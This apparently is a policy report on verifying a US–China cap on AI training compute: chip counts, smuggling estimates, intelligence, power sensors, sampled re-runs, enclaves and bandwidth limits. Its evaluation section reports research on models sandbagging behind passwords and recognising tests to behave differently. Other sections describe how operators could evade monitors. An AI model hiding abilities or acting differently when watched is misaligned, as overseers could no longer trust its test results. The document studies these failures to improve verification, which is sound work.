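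Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". AI companies rent computing from other firms, sometimes under secret arrangements, and the building looks the same whoever the customer is. Power readings alone would probably not identify a training run if a state were trying to mislead the analysts, though Scher and Thiergart think the readings might do so if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

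Satellite images can show a building without revealing its purpose. American satellites had photographed the building at al-Kibar in Syria before 2007, but analysts established that it was a nuclear reactor only that spring, after obtaining photographs taken inside it. By contrast, Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* discusses how researchers in 2021 recognised new fields of Chinese missile silos from commercial images. Missile silos have a distinctive shape, and these stood in open desert. A data centre is a plainer building, and an undeclared one would look like many legal ones.

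### Counting chips instead of buildings

Because of these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips. Few companies can make them, and counting them works equally well whether a violator puts them in one building or twenty. The basic calculation is:

unexplained chips = chips produced + chips imported − chips declared − chips retired

Here "produced" and "imported" cover everything acquired since the count began, net of exports. Suppose American analysts try to calculate China's balance a few years from now. The figures are invented, and the declared and retired totals are assumed to be exact.

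| | Number of chips | Possible error of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 1,800,000 | ±90,000 |
| Imported | 2,400,000 | ±120,000 |
| Declared | −3,700,000 | |
| Retired | −400,000 | |
| **Unexplained** | **100,000** | **up to ±210,000** |

The true remainder could range from 310,000 hidden chips to a shortfall of 110,000, which would mean that China had declared more chips than it had acquired. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is 150,000 (the square root of 90,000² + 120,000²), still five times the 30,000 chips the agencies need to find. To reduce the worst-case error to 30,000, the agencies would have to know the number of chips produced and imported to within about 0.7 per cent.

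Some of the 100,000 might be in warehouses, broken or already sold abroad, so the remainder doesn't prove a violation. A remainder of zero wouldn't prove compliance either.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity". At such plants, inspectors combine the accounts with cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

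A chip balance may show a gap months before a new data centre starts operating, because a violator has to obtain chips before it can train with them. However, customs and company records can take months to arrive, and a state that plans ahead may build up a hidden stock before the count begins.

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can already be traced to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a cluster of that size could still reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI's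 map of large data centres covered only about 15 per cent of the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips. If governments track every chip from the factory to a monitored building, agencies need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. This tracking requires access to every relevant factory, including China's.

### Smuggled chips and China's own production

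Estimates of China's stock of AI chips are much less accurate than 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute. Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

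Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. First, it took court cases and press investigations that alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000.

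The agreement between these routes is encouraging, though both involve a good deal of guesswork. Changing the assumed detection rate from 80 to 10 per cent would make the estimate eight times larger on the same evidence. A treaty assessor should not treat 660,000 as a measurement.

The study describes a case in which a chip balance did not add up even for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is larger than the hidden cluster in the training-cap example, and nobody has publicly shown where those processors went.

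Estimates of China's own production are also uncertain. Epoch AI's comparison implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, but does not separate the two. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum.

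Chips outside China complicate the count further. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, discusses chip sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. The number of chips sold this way is unclear, but orders to Southeast Asia, where many of those subsidiaries operate, surged over the previous year. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent. If a cap applies to chips anywhere, the count needs to include both the chips sold to foreign subsidiaries and those rented abroad.

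Most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary use, and China could declare them when an agreement began. Doing so would mean admitting that it had hardware the United States had tried to keep from it, and might expose the buyers to sanctions. Negotiators should therefore consider promising not to punish anyone for chips that China declares in its first inventory. The United States would dislike such an amnesty, but without one China would have a reason to hide chips even if it intended to respect the cap.

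### Trade, money and procurement

Customs records show who shipped what and where. A sudden rise in a region's chip imports far beyond what its declared data centres need would be a warning. But smugglers can mislabel a shipment or send it through another country. To catch this, American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report relayed in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers can show a diversion almost as it happens, but officials use them only for selected shipments they already suspect.

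Banks can flag unusual payments for chips, cooling or electrical equipment. Wasil and colleagues point to American rules that require banks to report suspicious transactions and that in one case led to arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. At around $30,000 a chip, 30,000 chips would cost $900 million, and payments that large usually leave records. These records may reveal a purchase months before installation, but intermediaries can hide the real buyer, and an honest company may buy the same equipment. Foreign banks would have much less to notice if a government built its own chips and paid its own suppliers.

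Public procurement notices can identify a buyer, a product and sometimes a delivery date. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. Such documents are much less likely to mention a programme that the government wants to hide, and officials could stop publishing them once they knew foreigners were reading them.

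### Intercepts and people

Signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) and hacking could reveal information about a training run that can't be learned from buildings and invoices. Agencies might intercept a message about the run, or steal records showing how many chips it used and for how long. An agency with continuing access might learn about the run on its first day, but it can't count on that access because a careful violator would keep sensitive work on isolated networks. Agencies are also reluctant to reveal what they have intercepted, because the target would then change its systems.

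People may know what a site is for before anyone installs a chip. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification, and satellite images among the less robust supplements. But they say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers and intelligence are. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

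If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting a violation in time, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent with 200 people and less than 10 per cent with 20. This calculation is too simple, because a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them closely. But it explains why a large construction project is riskier for a violator than a small research team.

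Rewards can encourage people to report violations. An American programme for reporting securities fraud offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, and Wasil and colleagues cite a case against Merrill Lynch in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million. An engineer who exposed a Chinese government project would run much greater risks than a banker in New York, and might need asylum for a whole family. CNAS (2025) proposes a whistleblower programme for American chip controls and suggests making enforcement of those controls a top intelligence priority, though it would then compete with other demands on intelligence collectors.

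*Espionage in Our AI Future*, published by the CIA in March 2026, argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI fills the information environment with disinformation and noise. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where officers will meet their sources. Human sources can also be wrong, as when a defector known as Curveball described nonexistent mobile biological weapons laboratories before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An assessor should therefore ask whether agencies could check an informant's story against images, purchases or intercepts before a government accuses anyone.

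### Estimates of the chance of detection

The published estimates focus more on how many chips a state could hide than on the chance of finding a particular site. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, the AI Futures Project estimates how much compute China could divert without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the range as 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its policies well.

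For the present stock of about 20 million chips, those percentages would give a range of 20,000 to 280,000. The hidden cluster in the training-cap example has 30,000 chips, which is near the bottom of that range. If the estimate is even roughly right, a well-prepared state could probably acquire enough chips for that cluster without leaving clear proof. An agency might still have strong suspicions, or find the site later from its operation. The comparison is only rough, because the percentages come from a scenario with a much larger world stock and different rules.

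*Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to be able to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of today's 20 million chips untracked. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The phrase "unambiguous evidence" matters because agencies' evidence is often ambiguous. The United States has accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found no indicators of a test in the images. The public evidence can't settle whether the accusation is true, but if it is, China must have gone to great lengths to hide the explosion. A warehouse suspected of holding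 AI chips could lead to a similar dispute.

Combining several weak sources can greatly improve detection, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose satellite images have a 40 per cent chance of revealing the six sites in time, chip accounts 30 per cent and human sources 40 per cent. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6), or 75 per cent. But suppose half of all violators are skilled enough to defeat every source, while against the other half the chances are 80, 60 and 80 per cent. Each source's average chance is unchanged, but the combined chance falls to 49 per cent. An assessor who assumed the sources were independent would be far too confident of detecting the skilled violators, who matter most.

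On current public evidence, agencies have a good chance of finding 100,000 chips in one new building if they are looking for it. If 30,000 chips are spread across six modest buildings, images have not been shown to reveal them, the chip balance is too imprecise, and detection may depend entirely on an informant or an intercept. The assessor should estimate a separate probability of detection for each case, and ask for classified evidence before putting the second much above 50%.

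### Research that needs few chips

Secret research is harder to find than a large training run because it may not need a large data centre. In the training-cap example, 1,000 chips could complete an experiment of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days using about 1.5 MW. Each experiment would use a thousandth of the compute permitted under the cap, but a series of them might produce a better algorithm that made the cap much less effective. The research could also take place in a declared data centre, among thousands of legitimate jobs.

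*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares detecting secret AI research with past efforts to detect secret weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. A nuclear programme, by contrast, has to obtain and process uranium or plutonium. Detecting secret AI research therefore has to rely more on human and signals intelligence.

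Stricter agreements are harder to verify from outside because they cover smaller clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At 1.5 kW each, 16 chips use 24 kW, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars. No satellite could identify a cluster that small. The parties could still enforce such a rule at known sites, but they would have very little chance of finding a small undeclared site from outside.

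*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests secure channels for whistleblowers and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project. It also proposes that leaders publicly declare secret research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. These measures could work well against a company or a rogue official, but they are much weaker against a government that has approved the project, since it would control the police who run the stings and the courts that protect the whistleblowers.

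Foreign agencies can also watch what researchers publish and where they go to work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. If specialists in efficient training methods suddenly stopped publishing, that might be a similar clue, though a weaker one, because AI companies already keep much of their best research secret for commercial reasons.

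## Checking declared data centres and the models in them

At a declared data centre, inspectors can go inside and ask for records. In the training-cap example, suppose the site has 100,000 chips, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 289 days. Inspectors have to establish that the operator's training runs happened as described and that the chips did no other large runs. They would begin by counting and identifying the chips, sealing the site so that the count stays correct, and recording the traffic on its cables. They would then compare the operator's log of its work with measurements of the hardware, and re-run a random sample of that work on equipment both sides trust.

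### Counting the chips and sealing the site

Operators usually mount eight AI chips in a server, so the site would have about 12,500 servers. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the declaration. Because a serial number label can be false, they would also open a random sample of servers and time a standard calculation on the chips inside. Scher and Thiergart believe states could begin physical inspections immediately if they agreed on access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their report, and its 2026 *Summary* of the report suggests inspections like those under the START nuclear treaties.

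The count goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a rack, so inspectors would leave cameras running and put seals on the servers to show whether anyone had opened them. Repairs make this harder. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate from Meta's experience of training its Llama 3 model that hardware fails unexpectedly about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 100,000-chip site would have about 48 failures a day. Many of the repairs would break a seal, so the parties would have to agree on who watches the technicians.

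Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location without a visit, which is useful if the owner does not want foreigners in the building. Several servers around the world would each send the chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and MIRI warns that present chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. An owner who extracted it could move the chip and leave a cheap device at the declared site to answer in its place.

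Inspectors in a data centre may learn things unrelated to the treaty. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that they can admit inspectors later without exposing it.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to record all the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world without showing it to inspectors. The device computes a hash of the data, a short string that is always the same for the same data but completely different if the data changes even slightly. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from its hash. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a separate secure facility, where computers check it. The operator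 can't substitute invented data, because its hash would be different.

The two sides do not need to trust the same processor. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that it sends only hashes. The device also blocks hidden messages by overwriting unused fields in the traffic and releasing data on a fixed schedule. Each side contributes half of the randomness this requires, so that neither controls the result.

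These recordings would prove what crossed the boundary if inspectors also watched the building to ensure that it had no other cable or radio link. They would not reveal a forbidden training run inside. Their main use is to make it hard to take the resulting model out, but this protection is incomplete. Tiny rounding differences between chips make a model's exact output slightly unpredictable, and an operator could exploit this to encode a message in the model's answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). A cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the 100,000-chip site, it would take less than five.

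Software that makes a model's output exactly reproducible would close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released some such software. But an operator might not need to take the model out. It could use the model for research inside the building and send out only the short answers.

Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation of it at 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000 megabits a second. Faster equipment exists for similar tasks, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

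### Comparing the log with the hardware

The operator would keep a log of which job each group of chips did, and when. The chips already measure their own power use, temperature and clock speed, and in tests in 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used these readings to identify hidden training about 98 per cent of the time. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so it could play back readings recorded during permitted work while the chips did something else.

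An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded changes in its current. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Training stands out because the chip regularly pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model's weights, which makes its current dip briefly.

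Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested their software on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth disguise mixed ordinary inference with short bursts of a light form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. The software caught this one only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98 per cent of the time after they added a rule for detecting the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At those speeds, the 289-day run would take between 400 and 940 days, so even a successful disguise would give the other side more warning.

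This approach depends on the inspectors having seen enough examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no such examples. It records the current of an H200 GPU doing only permitted work, and software then flags anything that looks different. With a good set of reference recordings, the software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of hidden training. In continuous monitoring, it also caught all 188 bursts of training inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

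The weakness of this method is the reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that 18 short samples of training, 90 seconds in total, were enough to ruin a set of 340 samples used to decide when to raise an alarm. The monitor then missed his best-hidden training run completely, and raised no false alarms that might have warned inspectors. It could still recognise undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. Inspectors would have to control the chips while making the recordings, and test the monitor with examples of well-hidden training.

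False alarms would also be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from the log together. Both experiments used single chips, and Kimpson's used a model with only 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times smaller than the largest. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham study whether one outside meter could detect training from a whole facility's power use, but their evidence comes from simulations.

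### Re-running a random sample

The strongest check on a log is to repeat some of the work it records. During a training run, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The operator would give inspectors a hash of each checkpoint when it is saved, along with hashes of the data and code. Later, the inspectors would pick an interval between two checkpoints at random. A trusted computer would load the first checkpoint, repeat the training and test whether the result matched the second. For inference, it would feed a recorded question to the declared model and compare the model's answer with the recorded one.

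Inspectors can't repeat everything, but they don't need to. If a share f of the records is false and they check n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| False share of records | 30 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of samples needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number of records. Suppose China declares 3.7 million chips, as in the earlier chip count, and each record covers an hour's work by 1,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, a year's work would come to about 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP, covered by about 32 million records. To hide 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half the cap and the suggested threshold for each check, China would have to falsify about 1.1 per cent of the records.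 A random sample of 280 would have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could re-run all 280 in 12 days. If China did all the hidden training at the 100,000-chip site, it would have to falsify 40 per cent of that site's records, and six samples from there would give the same chance.

The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, inspectors need twice as many samples. They must also choose the samples after the operator has handed over the hashes, and count any record the operator claims to have lost as false. They should sample by chip time instead of by job, because sampling by job could miss one huge job with a false record among millions of small jobs with accurate ones.

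Padding is harder to catch. An operator could log a real job but claim it needed twice as many chips as it did, leaving the spare chips free for secret work. The re-run would still give the right answer, so inspectors have to judge how efficiently the job should have run. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems, along with detecting code designed to fool a partial re-run.

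The trusted computer also has to handle some of the operator's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose housing it in a neutral data centre that both sides would guard. Data would enter encrypted, and only the result of a check would leave. Without such a centre, the operator would have to give a rival the model and its training data for a re-run. The political value of the sampling formula therefore depends on this data centre, which does not exist.

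### Work hidden in spare capacity

An operator could keep a truthful log and still do secret work between declared jobs. This work would use electricity, so a power meter should reveal it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much secret work the meter could miss, assuming that the meter is perfect and that re-running or some other check has already shown that the declared work took place.

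Hidden work is difficult to detect from energy use because the energy needed for one operation varies. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, an operation with 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator could do the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation while the inspectors had to allow for 2.19. A hidden operation with 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the energy saved on each declared operation would be enough for about two hidden ones.

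Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Their measurements imply that the most hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of that capacity, is the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

The first expression is the energy limit, and its 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power an idle chip draws. The second is the limit set by the remaining time, in which 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The two are equal when h is 0.42, which gives a hidden share of 1.16. A meter alone therefore can't rule out secret work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do if it spent all its time on declared 16-bit operations. This is a theoretical worst case, but the researchers carried out a real deception that hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using a suspicious amount of energy.

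Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the bound to 0.34, but only if inspectors can also observe the chips' clock speed. No method ready for use can do this, and without the clock speed the bound stays near 1. If the hidden work must also resemble a real language model, the bound falls to 0.071, or to 0.059 if inspectors can assume that the chips never cool down completely.

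If the same shares applied to the 100,000-chip site, whose maximum speed is 10^20 FLOP per second, a bound of 0.34 would mean that about 1.1 × 10^27 operations a year could be hidden, slightly more than the whole cap. At 0.059, the figure would be 1.9 × 10^26, below the threshold of 5 × 10^26. Power measurement could therefore support the cap, but only if several conditions all held, and inspectors can't yet meet them. The figures come from an older chip, and some of the hidden operations in the worst case would be useless for training. Kimpson and colleagues think that nobody could train a frontier model using only 8-bit numbers, and if hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the bounds of 1.16 and 0.34 drop to 0.66 and 0.23.

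### Security features on the chips

Some AI chips can already help prove which software they ran. In confidential computing, a chip keeps data and code in a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes every layer of software it loads and signs a report of the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who knows what the hashes should be can check the report before sending the enclave any data.

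In principle, this would give inspectors a much more exact record than a power meter could. A report of this kind shows which program the chip loaded, and with suitable software it could also cover the model and the data, without exposing any of them. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer and all the software inside the enclave. China would suspect that the US government could obtain Nvidia's keys, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's. Inspectors couldn't settle the matter by opening up a chip because, as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

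Confidential computing also has technical weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as needing more research before governments could rely on it to check AI chips. An attacker who measures a chip's power use or timing may be able to extract its secrets. If someone breaks the encryption built into the hardware, owners have to replace the chip. The survey also cites a finding that existing versions did not protect jobs spread over several AI chips, which would exclude any large training run. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would protect such jobs.

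A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing its inputs or relying on trust in a hardware manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares this method with other options. Enclaves are fast but depend on trust in the hardware, and repeating stretches of training from checkpoints takes little computation but gives only statistical confidence. Zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger mathematical assurance, which anyone can check, but they take a lot of computation. They also establish only the specific claim being proved. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed such a proof with little computation. A proof about the declared work also cannot show that the chips did nothing else.

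### Separate devices and limits on bandwidth

Inspectors could instead attach their own hardware to the servers. In one design, FlexHEG, a secure processor beside each AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. It can also control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A casing destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

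A monitoring processor can be slow and simple, which is an advantage over features built into the AI chip. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could make such processors together in an older type of chip factory, where neither has much to hide. Both sides would still have to trust the finished device, and the operator would be letting an outsider's processor read its chips' memory. The device would therefore have to be limited to reporting whether the memory's contents matched the declaration.

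Limiting bandwidth requires less access than any of these methods, because inspectors never look at the code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else could serve customers, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run.

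Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token travels in a 200-byte package, the figures Cankaya and colleagues use. The group then needs to send about 51 megabytes a second. Training a trillion-parameter model jointly with other groups might require it to send two terabytes at each exchange. With the limit set at 51 megabytes a second, each exchange would take 11 hours. Chips in ordinary training exchange data every few seconds, so the limit seems to make joint training impractically slow.

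But researchers at Google DeepMind described a training method in 2023, called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips exchange data about 500 times less often. If each step took 30 seconds, the groups would exchange data roughly every four hours. Compressing the data to a quarter of its size would cut the transfer time to under three hours, so the operator could train within the limit. Negotiators could instead allow only bare text at four bytes a token, which would stretch each uncompressed exchange to about 23 days. The right limit depends on training methods that keep improving, so the treaty should let a technical body tighten it. Inspectors must also make sure nobody adds a cable, and they would have to exempt groups of chips that do declared training.

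### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

An agreement may require tests of a model as well as limits on chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors then have to confirm they are testing the right model, protect both sides' secrets, and use tests that measure what matters.

A hash of a model's weights identifies the model exactly. The operator would register the hash when the laboratory tests the model, and enclaves in the data centres would report the hash of whatever model they load. If the two match, the weights are the same. Without enclaves, inspectors could pick answers to real customers from the recorded traffic, re-run the questions on the tested model and compare the results. This is better than sending test questions to the public service, because an operator could recognise the inspectors' account and connect it to a safer model.

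An exact match is also a very strict standard, because any further training changes the hash, even if it only corrects the model's spelling. Developers update their models often, so the parties would have to decide which changes require a new test. The same weights can also behave differently if the operator changes the instructions that accompany every question or gives the model new tools, such as control of a computer. The registered description should therefore include the instructions and tools.

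Confidential evaluations let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to the developer. Both sides would first review the test software. An enclave would then load it and report its hashes. If these were correct, the developer would send the encrypted weights, the inspectors would send the encrypted questions, and the enclave would release only the scores. *Double Blind Evals* warns that any software in the enclave that one side cannot examine might copy the data and send it elsewhere.

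Keeping a test's questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to pass. But the developer may then worry that a test for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, also contains prompts designed to extract trade secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore call for ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing more, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

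### What an evaluation can miss

Even a secure test of the right model may give the wrong answer. MIRI thinks that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A high score shows that the model can do something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't, since other testers might get better results with more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt.

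A developer can also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training the models on a few good examples of the task often revealed the hidden ability. Inspectors could use this technique only if the agreement let them train the model as well as question it.

A model can also recognise a test and behave differently without the developer's involvement. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish evaluations from records of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at it. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it, but this ability weakens any test of good behaviour, since the model might refuse a dangerous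 request only because it has detected the test. Recorded traffic could help here too, because real customers' questions do not look like tests, but they seldom involve the rare and dangerous situations that worry governments most.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could also train models to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this would probably be feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely hard for more capable ones. It would be unwise to count this training as verification, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

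In the training-cap example, evaluations can only be a cross-check. If a model is far more capable than its declared training compute suggests, inspectors have good reason to examine its records more closely, though the cause could be either a secret training run or a better algorithm. If an agreement requires safety tests before release, the evaluation is the main check, so its weaknesses matter much more.

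### How soon the methods could be ready

The three main studies cover much the same methods but organise them differently. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, of which one consists of security features on the chips, two use separate devices (network taps and sensors), and three rely on people. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that the system still works if one fails. Harack and colleagues concentrate on two options, in which either enclaves or network devices would produce the hashes and the neutral data centre would check them. Scher and Thiergart start from particular goals, such as locating chips, and ask which methods would achieve each.

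In the table, "new hardware" means new AI chips or new parts fitted directly to them.

| Study | Usable now | Needs development | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Sensors, basic network taps, trusted clusters and the software to analyse the data | More secure chip designs; the strongest network taps |
| Harack and colleagues | Outside monitoring; checks based on people, which states could set up fairly quickly | Existing enclaves, hardened against attack; network devices, perhaps within months; the neutral data centre | New on-chip features, which would take several years |
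| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, chip counts and cameras; whistleblowers and interviews | Bandwidth limits; partial re-running in a trusted data centre; secure evaluations | FlexHEG, which would take under two years to design and test; chips that prove their location; chips that can only do inference |

All three studies find that the methods available today rely mostly on people and physical access. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified now but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of development, although more access can often make up for missing technology.

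Researchers disagree about how far to rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, since conspirators may be loyal and good at lying. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on personnel checks alone. The more cautious view seems right for a run that a government has ordered, since the people who know about it would risk prison or worse by revealing it.

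The two groups also disagree about where the hardware should go. Baker and colleagues think that features on the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues see no obvious solution to the difficulties of adding new features to chips, and are more hopeful about separate devices. For an agreement between the United States and China, separate devices look like the better investment, because each side could inspect them and neither would have to trust the other's chipmakers. Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months to deploy them is optimistic, since Cankaya's network device was still a design in June 2026, almost a year after they published it.

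The 2026 experiments partly resolve Scher and Thiergart's doubts about using power readings against a state that is trying to deceive inspectors. Sensors can detect training on a single chip even when someone makes a moderate effort to disguise it. But nobody has yet shown that the sensors work on thousands of chips at once, or against an opponent who has studied the detector and adapted to it.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or delay between chips, and only three include re-running declared work. They are less worried than the other researchers about gaps in the technology, because inspectors at a known site can switch the chips off as a fallback. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues likewise requires chips that cannot be monitored adequately to stay off, with inspectors confirming that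 they are not running.

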